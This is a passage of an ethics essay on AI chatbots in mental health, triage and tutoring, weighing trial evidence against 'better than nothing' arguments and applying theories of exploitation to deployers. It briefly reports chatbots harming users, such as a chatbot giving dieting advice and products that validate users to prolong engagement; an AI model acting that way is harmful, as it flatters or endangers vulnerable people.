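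Group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety, even though members attended on average more than ten of the twelve sessions. Kai did better than that particular human service, but this doesn't show it would do better than a good one. Group therapy helped with depression more than waiting did, and Kai's advantage over it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shoshani and colleagues present Kai as a complement to traditional care.

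Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that compared AI with individual therapists. Limbic, a British company, gave 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety one text session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a language model alone, with the same model plus Limbic's own software, or with one of six licensed therapists. Raters who did not know who or what had delivered each session judged the transcripts, and Limbic's system scored higher than the therapists. The scores measure how well a session follows the method, so they can't show whether anybody recovered. The therapists also had to type, which is not how most of them work.

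### The people the trials leave out

Most of the people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey who relied on AI alone had recently had suicidal thoughts, but trials mostly exclude such people or include few of them. Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, a copy of Therabot's registry entry, lists the exclusions in the table above. They rule out people already in treatment for suicidality, so the trial might have admitted someone who was suicidal but untreated. That person would still have had safeguards that consumer apps seldom offer.

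Dartmouth staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a bad reply. The 106 users sent about 27,600 messages, so corrections were rare, at roughly one for every 2,100 messages. But at a rate of 28 interventions per 106 users, a service with 10,000 users would need about 2,600. A company that offers the chatbot without staff review is offering a service the trial didn't test.

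Small trials can also miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 200, a trial with 106 users has a 59 per cent chance of including no such case. The same chatbot would harm 5,000 people in a million. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 review, Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and colleagues catalogued 22 types of harm from language model chatbots but acknowledged that it is unclear how often they occur.

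High-risk users may benefit more than others. Sohn and colleagues found larger effects on depression among people who already had symptoms, and in the Kai trial the loneliest students gained most. But in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people who had been in psychiatric hospital reported harmful chatbot behaviour far more often than other users. An average benefit measured in students with mild symptoms doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms for someone in crisis. Varadarajan and colleagues also note that people engage much less with self-directed digital programmes in ordinary life than in studies.

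Only one of the trials that Sohn and colleagues list recruited people from waiting lists for treatment. Its participants were 60 Australians with eating disorders, who had a single session. Another trial tested Tessa, the chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association later took down, on 700 women at high risk of eating disorders. That version chose from prewritten replies. The company running Tessa later added generative AI, so the trial was poor evidence about the version that gave out dieting advice. Any developer that updates its model every few months faces the same difficulty.

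### Triage: the tool and the person using it

In triage, a wrong answer can mean that someone with a heart attack stays at home. SmarterArticles describes a study by Rachel Draelos and colleagues, published in February 2026, in which 16 physicians assessed 888 chatbot answers to 222 questions written to resemble those of patients. The physicians rated 5 per cent of Claude's answers and 13.5 per cent of GPT-4o's as unsafe. Those rates are worrying, but the study had no comparator, such as what the same patient would have done after a web search or a call to a busy receptionist.

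In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. For the control group, "nothing" included a search engine. The models tested are now old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but that may not help much if people leave out the symptom that matters or ignore good advice.

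Evidence from working clinics mostly concerns access. Habicht and colleagues (2024), several of them at Limbic, studied a self-referral chatbot in 28 English talking therapy services and about 129,000 patients. Referrals rose by 15 per cent in services that used it and by 6 per cent in matched services that did not. The gain is real, but it is weak evidence of whether the sickest patients are seen first. A more informative trial for patients who can reach their clinic only through automated triage would assign some clinics to the system and others to a staffed telephone line, then compare how many patients ended up in hospital.

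### Tutoring, during and after

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a World Bank programme in Nigeria. For six weeks in 2024, first-year senior secondary pupils attended after-school English sessions where they used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. These pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than pupils outside the programme on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher on English alone. Those are large gains for six weeks, but the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of more time with a teacher. The hypothetical pupil whose school cannot find a mathematics teacher would get the AI without the teacher.

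Some trials compared AI with better teaching. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much, in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class. In a British trial from Google and the education company Eedi, pupils helped by an AI whose messages a human tutor checked solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils helped by human tutors alone. Like Therabot, that service included human supervision.

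A trial in a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024), found that AI help could leave pupils worse off. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutor version that offered hints written with teachers' input, or with only their books and notes. The standard chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the standard chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while the scores of pupils who had used the tutor version were not significantly different.

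The better-than-nothing argument depends on when results are measured. A school that counted correct answers during practice would have reported success. The argument is also harder to make for tutoring than for therapy, because a pupil without AI can still learn from a textbook.

### The AZT trials

Even when a service is better than nothing, someone can object that nothing is the wrong comparison. Medical researchers argued over this in the 1990s. In 1994, an American and French trial showed that giving the drug AZT to women with HIV during pregnancy and labour, and then to their newborns, cut the share of infected babies from about 25 to 8 per cent. The drugs cost more than $800 for each mother and child, and the regimen required early antenatal care and an intravenous drip. Researchers then began testing shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. Most of these trials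 gave some women a placebo.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the advocacy group Public Citizen attacked the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They argued that because researchers knew AZT worked, they owed every participant an effective treatment, wherever she lived. The trials should instead compare the short course with the long one, as a Harvard team was doing in Thailand. Lurie and Wolfe also rejected the reply that the local standard of care was no treatment. These women went untreated, they said, because their governments couldn't afford the price that drug companies had set, not because any doctor had judged them better off without treatment.

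Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defended the trials. They argued that health ministries needed to know whether a course they could afford was better than no treatment, which was what their patients had. A trial that compared only the short and long courses might not have shown this if the short one did worse, as seemed likely. Infection rates also varied too much between places for old figures to replace a placebo group. They added that the women in the placebo group got no less care than they would have without the trial.

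In 1998, a placebo-controlled trial in Bangkok found that a short course of zidovudine cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV from 18.9 to 9.4 per cent. The result let poor countries adopt the treatment, and researchers stopped giving placebos in similar trials. It did not resolve Lurie and Wolfe's complaint, which was about the women who had received the placebo.

The philosopher Alex John London later pointed out that "local standard of care" can mean either what patients in a place actually get or what experts there judge they should get. Varmus and Satcher relied mainly on the first meaning. Under the second, a local standard can be much better than nothing.

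The default rule in the current Declaration of Helsinki (2024), the World Medical Association's code for medical research, is closer to Lurie and Wolfe's position. Researchers must test a new intervention against the best proven one. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven intervention exists, or if they have compelling methodological reasons and participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from missing the best proven treatment. Effective treatments for depression exist, so a trial that leaves depressed people on a waiting list needs the second exception. Four weeks of waiting with mild symptoms may qualify, but leaving suicidal patients untreated would not.

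This partly explains why high-risk people are missing from the trials, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. The declaration also tells researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable groups against the harms of including them. Researchers could give everyone in a high-risk group the usual care and give a randomly chosen half the chatbot as well.

### A start-up, a clinic and a state

The Declaration of Helsinki governs research, which most deployers are not doing. But they face two separate questions that the AZT dispute also raised. One is what would be useful to know, and the other is what somebody owes the people concerned. Varmus and Satcher had a good answer to the first, and Lurie and Wolfe pressed the second.

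A start-up with no duty to provide therapists can reasonably compare its chatbot with what its users would otherwise have, as Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum proposed for regulators, but it has to describe that alternative honestly. For many users the alternative is ChatGPT, a crisis line or a friend, and people with mild symptoms might recover anyway. If the start-up advertises its chatbot as being as good as a therapist, it needs a trial comparing the two to support that claim.

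A clinic choosing among services should compare the chatbot with the best thing it could buy for the same money, such as a workbook with a weekly phone call. Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A critical discussion of strategies and ramifications of implementing conversational agents*, describe stepped care, in which patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to work and move up if it fails. A chatbot could be an early step. But stepped care assumes that light treatments bring a significant benefit, and Herbener and colleagues note that using a chatbot adds the assumption that chatbots do too. Someone also has to notice when a patient is not improving, so that the patient can move to more intensive treatment.

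For a state with a legal duty to treat patients or teach children, London's second meaning fits better, and the state's own clinical guidelines or curriculum often set the standard. Comparing the AI service only with the queue would reward the state for failing in that duty. If the woman's wait grew to a year and its value to her fell from 3 to 1, the chatbot's advantage would rise from 2 to 4 even though the chatbot was no better.

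Judging an AI service against adequate care does not require withholding a useful tool until the state can afford something better, and withholding it would be a mistake. A health ministry can compare the chatbot with waiting in the queue to decide whether to offer it this month, and with adequate care to decide whether the ministry has done its duty. The short course of AZT was worth giving in 1998, but there was no reason to record the women who received it as having had the best treatment.

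### When users think the service is more than it is

This matters for consent because users seldom know what a service was shown to be better than. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. That trust may be part of why Therabot helped them, but it could also lead a user to assume that the chatbot does other things professionals do, such as noticing that she has missed a week or calling someone if she stops replying.

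Whether such a mistake undermines her consent depends on which of her decisions it affects. Suppose the woman on the waiting list thinks the chatbot is worth 8 to her when it is worth 5. She would still choose it over a wait worth 3 if she knew the truth. But the mistake may lead her to give up her place in the queue or ignore a worsening symptom, because she thinks she is already in treatment. She would then be using the chatbot in place of a therapist without knowingly agreeing to it.

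If the chatbot is really worth only 2 to her, as it might be if it reinforces her despair, her mistake has changed her choice. She would refuse the chatbot if she knew this, and a deployer that knows she would, or could easily have found out, can't rely on her agreement. We have the least evidence about the people most at risk of this second mistake.

Experience does not reliably correct these beliefs. In the Turkish trial, pupils who used the standard chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutor version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Someone who feels helped by a chatbot one night has learned something about that night, but she can't observe how she would have been months later without it.

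The deployer can usually do more about this than the user can. It could tell the user that it tested the chatbot for four weeks against a waiting list, that staff read the replies during the trial but no longer do, and that the trial left out people in treatment for suicidal thoughts. It could then ask the user what the chatbot will do if they say they want to die, and explain again if they get it wrong. Few people would learn as much from the terms of service. A school could tell parents how pupils did in an exam they sat without the AI tutor, as well as how many exercises they finished with it.

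## Can a service exploit people who agree to it and benefit?

A woman on a waiting list may know exactly how little a chatbot's trials have shown, choose it anyway and feel better for using it. She can still have a complaint if the company used her lack of alternatives to get terms it should not have asked for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Taking advantage of a weakness is not always unfair, as when a chess player attacks a poor defence. The exploiter must also gain something. An employer who refuses to hire a woman because of her race wrongs her but does not exploit her, because he gains nothing. Some exploitation harms its victim, as sex trafficking does, but philosophers have argued most about deals that benefit both sides, where the wrong is harder to identify.

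*Exploitation as a Path to Development* (Barnes 2013) gives a standard example. A tow-truck driver who normally charges $10 finds a motorist stuck in a ditch during a snowstorm and demands $200. She is in no danger, but she would pay up to $250 to avoid waiting for someone else. Any price between $10 and $250 leaves both better off, so they have a gain of $240 to divide. At $200, the driver gets $190 and the motorist gets $50. She agrees and benefits, yet he seems to have exploited her.

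Her lack of alternatives is not enough to make it exploitation. Barnes also imagines a driver who desperately needs a new battery and buys one from the only mechanic in town. He doesn't exploit her by charging his usual price, even though she has little choice, but he probably does if he doubles it because he can see that she is desperate.

### Unfair terms, unmet needs and power

Alan Wertheimer proposed the best-known account of unfair terms in *Exploitation* (1996). He compared the actual price with a hypothetical market price, roughly what an informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither was under pressure. On this account, the driver exploits the motorist because she pays 20 times the usual rate.

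A simpler rule would require both sides to gain equally, but it gives the wrong answer when someone's life is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she would have given everything she owned for it, she gets most of the gain, and the rule implies that she is exploiting the seller. Wertheimer's test avoids this result because it compares the price with what water sells for in ordinary conditions, which is far less than $1,000.

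Vrousalis (2017) argues in *Exploitation* that market prices are still a poor guide to whether people are exploited. He imagines a society with very many women and few men, in which women work long hours raising babies for pay while men work little and earn a great deal. Every market is competitive, so the pay is fair by Wertheimer's test, but the men seem to exploit the women.

Other philosophers look at how the exploiter treats the other person. Ruth Sample, in *Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong* (2003), holds that exploitation fails to respect people by treating them as mere means, and ties respect to what they need to live well. Jeremy Snyder argues that employers owe their workers a duty of beneficence, and so should concern themselves with their needs. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, thinks it is degrading to have one's vulnerability used and shameful to use someone else's.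 All these views face the difficulty of distinguishing bad uses of a vulnerability from acceptable ones. A rich surgeon who treats a patient's diseased liver profits from the patient's vulnerability, for example, but that alone hardly makes her an exploiter.

Vrousalis's own answer is that exploitation is a form of domination. Someone exploits another person by benefiting from a deal in which he has power over her and uses it to make her serve his ends. Doctors and teachers also have power over patients and pupils, but good ones use it to help them pursue health and knowledge, which they have reason to want anyway. Pimps and bullies get people to do things they have reason to do only because the pimp or bully has power over them. By this standard, a therapy chatbot should be judged by whether it helps users towards not needing it.

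### A chatbot worth 4 to its user and 20 to its owner

Suppose a user gains 4 from a chatbot after paying for it, and its owner gains 20, with 8 from her subscription and 12 from her data. Without the deal, both gain 0. In this invented example, a unit is worth the same to both sides.

The 20 has to be what the owner keeps after costs. Defenders of sweatshops make a similar point about a $100 pair of shoes for which the worker gets $1. The company does not keep the other $99, because most of it goes to materials, transport, advertising and shops. A chatbot company also has to pay for computing and staff, so its revenue per user is a poor measure of how much it gains.

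The deal creates a total gain of 24, and the user gets a sixth of it. The table shows what happens when the terms change.

| Terms | User, owner | Equal division | Wertheimer | Sample and Snyder | Vrousalis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary price, and she can leave at any time | 4, 20 | Exploitation | No exploitation if informed, unpressured people would accept these terms | Depends on whether the owner ignores her needs | No exploitation |
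| Price 3 higher for users who sound desperate | 1, 23 | Exploitation | Exploitation | Exploitation | Exploitation if she can't easily leave |
| No subscription | 12, 12 | No exploitation | Probably none | Probably none | No exploitation |
| No subscription, but she loses her whole history if she leaves, and the owner uses this to keep her | 12, 12 | No exploitation | Depends on whether informed people would accept this | Exploitation | Exploitation |

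The unequal split in the top row is not enough to show exploitation, because on Wertheimer's account there is no ground for complaint if people with good alternatives would accept the same terms. Charging desperate users extra is like the tow truck case, and nearly every account condemns it. The bottom row has an equal split, but the owner profits from having made the service hard to leave, so an account that considers only how the benefits are split would miss the problem.

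A user's benefit alone is also a bad measure of exploitation. If the chatbot kept a suicidal user alive, it might be worth 400 to her. She would then get more than 95 per cent of the gain, and under the equal division rule, the company would be the victim. A company could defend almost any terms by citing how much its most desperate users benefit, so it is better to ask what it charges them and how it uses its power over them.

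### The nonworseness claim

Even if the split is unfair, the company can reply that it could have offered nothing. Wertheimer gave this reply its name, the nonworseness claim, although he rejected it himself. Berkey, in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, sets out how it leads to a defence of exploitation. Applied to the chatbot, the argument is:

1. The company may leave the user alone, in which case both get 0.
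2. The deal gives her 4 and the company 20, she agrees to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. A deal like that cannot be morally worse than no deal.
4. An act that is no worse than a permissible act is also permissible.
5. So the company may offer the deal.

This is the better-than-nothing argument with its moral assumptions stated. It is appealing because people object to exploitation out of concern for the person who gets the bad deal, and that person would rather have 4 than 0.

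The argument does not help a deployer that already owes her help. A health service with a legal duty to treat her may not leave her alone, so its defence fails at the first step. The argument applies to a start-up that owes her nothing. Anyone who thinks such a company can still exploit her has to reject one of the other steps or show that the start-up may not leave her alone either.

Hughes (2019), in *Exploitation, Deontological Constraints, and Shareholder Theory*, uses two examples to argue against the nonworseness claim. In the first, a dentist who has no duty to treat a patient offers a crown, admits that it is shoddy, and fits it when the patient agrees. The patient is better off than with no crown. In the second, a man neglects his partner, who knew he would and still prefers the relationship to being single. If the nonworseness claim is right, neither the patient nor the partner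 has grounds for complaint. Hughes thinks both clearly do, because someone who takes on a patient or a relationship has to meet the standards that come with it.

Some of our disapproval of the dentist may come from the harm shoddy work does to other people by damaging trust in dentists. Our disapproval in the case of neglect is harder to explain this way, since neglect can happen in private. A company that knows its chatbot handles suicidal users badly, could fix it, and does not bother because the chatbot is already better than being on a waiting list is more like the dentist than the case of neglect.

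A company might say that it has to put its shareholders first. Hughes argues that this defence does not fit with the nonworseness claim, whose most natural support is the view that only results matter. If only results matter, managers should neglect their shareholders whenever doing so would do more good. But if managers have duties that results do not override, they may owe some to customers too.

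### If a fairer deal was possible

The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson presented the problem as a conflict between four claims, each of which seems true:

- Unfair deals are wrong.
- A deal that both sides agree to and gain from is better than no deal.
- Permissible acts are better than wrong ones.
- Nobody ordinarily has to make a deal just because both sides would gain.

If offering the user 4 is wrong, and offering her nothing is worse, then offering her nothing is wrong too. This contradicts the claim that nobody has to make a deal.

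Ferguson solved this by weakening the nonworseness claim. If some deals would benefit both sides, at least one of them must be better than no deal, but the others need not be. In the example, the 12–12 deal is better than leaving the user alone, but the 4–20 deal can be worse, because the company could have dropped the subscription and chose not to. Under the weaker claim, the company always has some permissible way to help her, since a fair division of a gain must lie between the worst terms each side would accept.

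This fits the common view that exploiters behave worse than people who don't get involved. But it also implies that a company charging the unfair rate would act better by withdrawing from the market and leaving its users with nothing. That seems bad for the people whose treatment prompted the complaint.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that the trouble comes from the word "worse", which can refer to how things turn out or to how someone acts. Things may turn out better if the company offers the unfair deal than if it offers nothing, while the company still acts wrongly by offering it. Faraci defends what he calls the Reasonable View, that a deal can be wrong even though other people should do nothing that would lead the exploiter to withdraw it. Three principles show how the parts can fit together:

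1. It is good, but not required, to make people better off.
2. Anyone who does so must divide the gains fairly, if a fair division is possible and permissible.
3. It is wrong to force people to do what they are entitled not to do.

The company need not offer the chatbot, but if it does, it must offer fair terms. A regulator that can only allow the deal or end it cannot make the terms fair, and ending the deal would leave the user worse off by 4. So the regulator is right to allow the deal, even though the company is wrong to offer it on those terms. Faraci assumes that the regulator cannot improve the terms. If the regulator could require the company to drop the subscription without driving it out of business, this reason for allowing the deal would no longer apply.

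Defenders of the nonworseness claim find it odd that someone who helps a little should owe more than someone who doesn't help at all. Faraci agrees that it would be bizarre to require people who give anything to charity to give a tenth of their income, while requiring nothing of everyone else. But the company is also dividing gains that it and the user produce together, and the question of how to divide them fairly arises only once those gains exist.

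I find this the most convincing reply for most consumer chatbots, 

because it lets a critic condemn the terms without wanting to take the service away from people who have nothing better.

### Whether the company may walk away

Muñoz describes the central case in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his eyesight. You have the money but will give it to him only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day. Bob would gladly accept, because going blind would be worse. Horton (2019) challenges the assumption that the exploiter could permissibly do nothing in *The Exploitation Problem*.

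Bob's labour is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could ask for much less work, in decent conditions, and still break even. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm if nobody has to sacrifice anything to do so and it breaks no other moral rule. On this view, exploiting Bob and ignoring him are both wrong, so you cannot defend exploiting him by pointing out that you could have ignored him.

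In the chatbot example, the company could pass its whole gain of 20 on to the user and be no worse off than without her. If she faces serious harm, Horton's principle implies that the company may not leave her with nothing. It also implies that a company wrongs people in serious need if it could run a helpful chatbot at no loss and doesn't. Few companies would accept that, though the principle is modest.

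Muñoz objects that a break-even deal may not exist. Hong Kong lets foreign domestic workers stay only while they have an employer, and many of them work 15 hours a day, six days a week. The government there probably could not work out which improvements to their terms would cost it nothing. If the only choices are to exploit Bob, give him the $1,000 or keep the money, Horton's principle does not require giving, because giving is costly. But exploiting Bob still seems wrong.

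Muñoz instead uses another of Horton's cases to argue that an act can be wrong even if it is no worse than a permissible one. A building is about to fall on two children. You can save one by holding open a small gap, or both by holding open a larger one, and either way the weight will crush your arms. You may refuse to help, because nobody has to give up their arms. But if you do help, saving only one child is wrong, even though it is better than saving none, because you could save both without any further injury.

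Some design choices in AI services are like the choice between the gaps. If two ways of responding to a user in crisis cost the company the same and one is safer, the company's right to stay out of the market does not give it a right to use the less safe one. But moving from the 4–20 deal to the 12–12 deal would cost the company 8, and Muñoz admits that the comparison does not help with this case. If people may protect their own interests by refusing to help, it is unclear why they may not do so by keeping more of the gain. His answer shows that beneficial exploitation can be wrong without contradiction, but explaining why it is wrong still requires an account of fairness, respect or domination.

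Berkey also considers a man who has one dose of a drug that ten people will die without. He has a duty to supply it to one of them at a reasonable price, but he gives it to one in exchange for 90 per cent of her future income. Berkey argues that the man wrongs all ten, since the nine who begged for the same bad deal get even less. If a company owes fair help to people in crisis, its duty may therefore extend beyond its subscribers to people who could not afford to subscribe.

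### Does valid consent cancel the unfairness?

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, now defends a view much more favorable to deployers. On this view, a person offered unfair terms has a claim to better ones, but she waives that claim if she validly consents. Exploitation therefore wrongs her only if her consent is invalid.

Ferguson points out that people are allowed to consent to deals that usually leave them worse off, such as buying cigarettes or lottery tickets, and their consent is enough if it is valid. People are also allowed to give things away. Ferguson considered selling a neighbour an old smartwatch worth about $75 for $20, but gave it to her instead. If an owner may accept $75 or nothing, it is hard to see why they may not accept $20.

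Ferguson also makes an argument about rights. Suppose the user has a right to fair terms because they serve her interests. Having no deal would serve her interests even less than having an unfair one, so by the same reasoning she would have a right to a deal, which the company is assumed not to owe her. Ferguson thinks the wrongs to look for are fraud, coercion, and pressure that prevents clear thinking. These invalidate consent, and they are usually also how the exploiter gets such good terms.

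The comparison with gifts is weaker than it looks. Ferguson chose to forgo $75 he could have had, but nobody has offered the user the 12–12 deal. He considers the reply that sellers differ from givers because a seller would gladly take more. He answers that the other party may be unable to know this, so whether that party does wrong would be a matter of luck. But a company that sets a take-it-or-leave-it price knows that its users would rather pay less.

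Faraci offers a different objection. If I owe you $100, offer $50, and you take it because you have no way of getting the rest, I still owe you $50. Ferguson could answer that the company had no debt to the user before they dealt with each other. The question is then whether the user can waive a duty that arises only when they deal, if the company refuses to deal with her unless she does. If the stronger side could remove the duty by setting that condition, the duty would protect almost nobody who needs it, which is a good reason to think that accepting the terms does not waive it.

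If that is right, a deployment can be wrong because it exploits someone, even though her consent is valid. Her agreement still lets the company run the chatbot and read her messages, but the company owes her better terms, and perhaps a refund. Someone whose consent was invalid can demand that the company stop, but someone it exploits may want the service to continue at a fair price. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues that people can have a claim to redress even if they benefited and consented.

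Exploitation does not require desperation. In an example Vrousalis uses, Charlotte loves Werther, who cares nothing for her, and gives him everything she has. He accepts it all and does nothing to discourage her. Her consent is free and informed, but he still exploits her. A lonely user who pays for more and more time with a companion app may be in a similar position, though she has a stronger complaint than Charlotte if the company designed the app to make her attached.

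### Price, data, time and liability

Price is the easiest term to check. A flat subscription that people with good alternatives also pay is hard to fault on Wertheimer's test, but a price that rises with a user's distress would fail it. Because a chatbot can detect distress, a company could set prices this way more precisely than any tow-truck driver could.

It is harder to judge whether users get a fair exchange for their intimate data, because Wertheimer's test requires an informed buyer and few users know what the company will do with the data. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found that in early 2023 Luka had no proper legal basis for processing users' data, explained the processing inadequately and had no effective way of keeping children out. These were findings of privacy breaches, not exploitation.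 But a company that doesn't explain what data it takes cannot rely on users' agreement to the exchange, and on Ferguson's view the unfairness then wrongs them.

Designs that prolong use can set the user's interests against the owner's. A user may get most of the benefit in the first half hour, then lose sleep while every further hour brings the owner more data or advertising. In the month-long experiment with ChatGPT, people whose feelings it validated more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards, so a company could increase use by making its product agree with people. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they use what people tell them. The commission was opening an inquiry and did not accuse any company of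 breaking the law.

Long use does not prove exploitation. The Ash users who mentioned the cost of therapy also used the app more, perhaps because they had nowhere else to go. On Vrousalis's account, it matters why they stay. An app that reminds a user to call a friend helps her act for her own reasons, while one that makes her feel guilty about logging off uses its power over her.

Disclaimers of liability shift part of the cost to users without changing the price. Suppose that the user's gain of 4 from the chatbot leaves out a rare risk: bad advice does harm worth 600 to one user in 200, an average loss of 3 per user. If the company has to pay compensation, its gain falls to 17 and the user keeps 4. If she has signed away her claim, the company keeps 20 and her expected gain falls to 1. A user with twice the risk who has signed away her claim has an expected loss of 6, so she ends up 2 worse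 off on average, and the nonworseness claim does not apply to her deal.

OpenAI cited such terms in November 2025, when it responded to a Californian lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. It denied responsibility for his death and argued, among other defences, that under its terms people use the service at their own risk. A court may give such a clause little weight, especially against a child. The moral objection is that the clause is worst for the users at highest risk, who are also the least able to go elsewhere.

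### Free and non-profit tools

Even if exploitation requires a gain, a tool that is free or comes from a charity may still exploit people, because a free service can bring its owner a great deal. In the example, the owner still gets 12 from data after dropping the subscription. Losing money overall, as many start-ups do, doesn't rule out exploitation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who takes an unfair benefit has exploited the other person, even if unforeseen costs leave the exploiter worse off. It is less clear whether someone who intends to benefit but never does exploits anyone.

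Non-profit bodies can gain too. A university may get publications and grants from its chatbot, and a health service may save the cost of a counsellor. The benefit may also go to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a hospital's patients among those who may gain when medical interns work long hours for low pay. A health service that uses its chatbot savings to treat other patients spends the money well, but the savings still come from the people who accepted the chatbot, and the service has to ask whether those people gave up too much.

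A charity that collects no data, saves no money and offers its tool purely to help has a good defence against the charge of exploitation. It may still do wrong in other ways. For example, if its chatbot gives dangerous advice, the charity could be accused of carelessness, as could a volunteer dentist who fitted bad crowns for free.

The accounts so far mostly judge one deal at a time. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises this approach for treating background injustice as irrelevant. A user may get fair terms from a free tool that she needs only because her government has underfunded therapy for years. No deployer has exploited her, but Barnes argues that there is still a duty to address the conditions that leave people open to bad offers. Barnes adds that the nonworseness claim hides this duty because it compares the deal only with neglect.

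## What happens to human help when people accept AI instead?

The nonworseness claim covers only deals that harm nobody else, but a patient who accepts a chatbot can affect patients who never use it. If a health service hires fewer therapists because enough people have accepted the chatbot, everyone who depends on the service has less chance of seeing a therapist, including those who asked for one. The chatbot's users cannot agree to this on other patients' behalf, because people can waive only their own claims.

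### A hundred patients

Suppose a clinic offers a chatbot to each of its 100 patients. Accepting makes a patient 2 units better off, but it also leads the clinic to cut a little staff time, which leaves each of the other 99 patients 0.1 units worse off. The numbers are invented, and the table shows how patients fare compared with patients at a clinic that never offered the chatbot.

| Number who accept | Each patient who accepts | Each patient who refuses |
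|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| 21 | 0 | −2.1 |
| 60 | −3.9 | −6.0 |
| 100 | −7.9 | – |

Each of the 100 patients is 2 better off accepting than refusing, however many others accept, so they all have good reason to accept. If they all do, each gains 2 from their own choice but loses 9.9 because of the other 99, and ends up 7.9 worse off. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the clinic surveyed its patients, all of them would truthfully say they preferred having the chatbot to not having it, though none would have said they preferred a chatbot and a smaller staff to the clinic as it was.

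The result depends on how much each acceptance harms other patients. If each one left every other patient worse off by less than about 0.02, everyone would still gain when all 100 accepted. If the chatbot dealt with simple problems and the clinic kept its staff, each acceptance might shorten the queue for the rest. Real harms would also be spread less evenly across acceptances than in the example, since a clinic cannot cut a hundredth of a counsellor's post. The first 30 acceptances might harm nobody, and the next might lead the clinic to cut a whole post.

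The patients who accept the chatbot do nothing wrong, because the clinic decides whether to cut staff. But the clinic cannot use their consent to justify the cut, since each patient agreed only to use the chatbot.

### Pugh's three justifications

The American sociologist Allison Pugh gives reasons to expect such cuts in *The Last Human Job* (2024). According to Thomé's (2025) review, *The Irreducible Link*, Pugh interviewed about 100 people, mainly therapists, doctors and teachers, along with some of the people they served and some designers of AI systems. She also spent 300 hours observing clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory. She uses the term "connective labor" for the work of understanding another person so that they feel seen.

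Pugh found that people justify using AI for this work by saying that it is better than nothing, that it is better than humans, or that AI and humans are better together. She discusses all three in *The Humanity of Connective Labor*, an episode of Human Centered, a podcast from a research centre at Stanford.

Pugh thinks many engineers sincerely believe that AI is better than nothing. One had built an AI palliative care consultant because poor patients seldom get good access to a human one. She replies that this uses technology to solve a problem that politics created, and that governments could solve it by fully funding clinics and schools and hiring enough staff.

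Pugh argues that an employer who finds that a machine can do someone's job usually lets that person go. She therefore calls it naive to expect AI to take over the drudgery and free staff to spend time with patients or pupils, as people who say that AI and humans are better together often do. If she is right, accepting AI leaves other patients worse off even when the AI does only the paperwork.

Pugh thinks the strongest of the three arguments for AI is that it can be better than humans, because people confide in computers more readily. One doctor had spent years winning the trust of a poor boy and his mother. When the mother asked for help with his weight, the doctor told him to drink fewer sodas. The boy cried, and the doctor never saw him again. Pugh answers that computers judge people too, as when an insurer uses their data to set premiums. That may be true, but it doesn't help the boy,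 who needed a doctor who wouldn't shame him. Thomé takes Pugh's book to mean that AI is better only than a bad professional.

Pugh also describes how human help can become bad enough to replace. Employers make staff follow scripts and record everything they do, which leaves less time for the person in front of them. Doctors told her that electronic health records had done this to their work. Once the human service gets worse, automating it seems like a small loss or even a relief. The poor human help that the better-than-nothing argument compares with AI may therefore come partly from the same cost-cutting that leads employers to buy AI.

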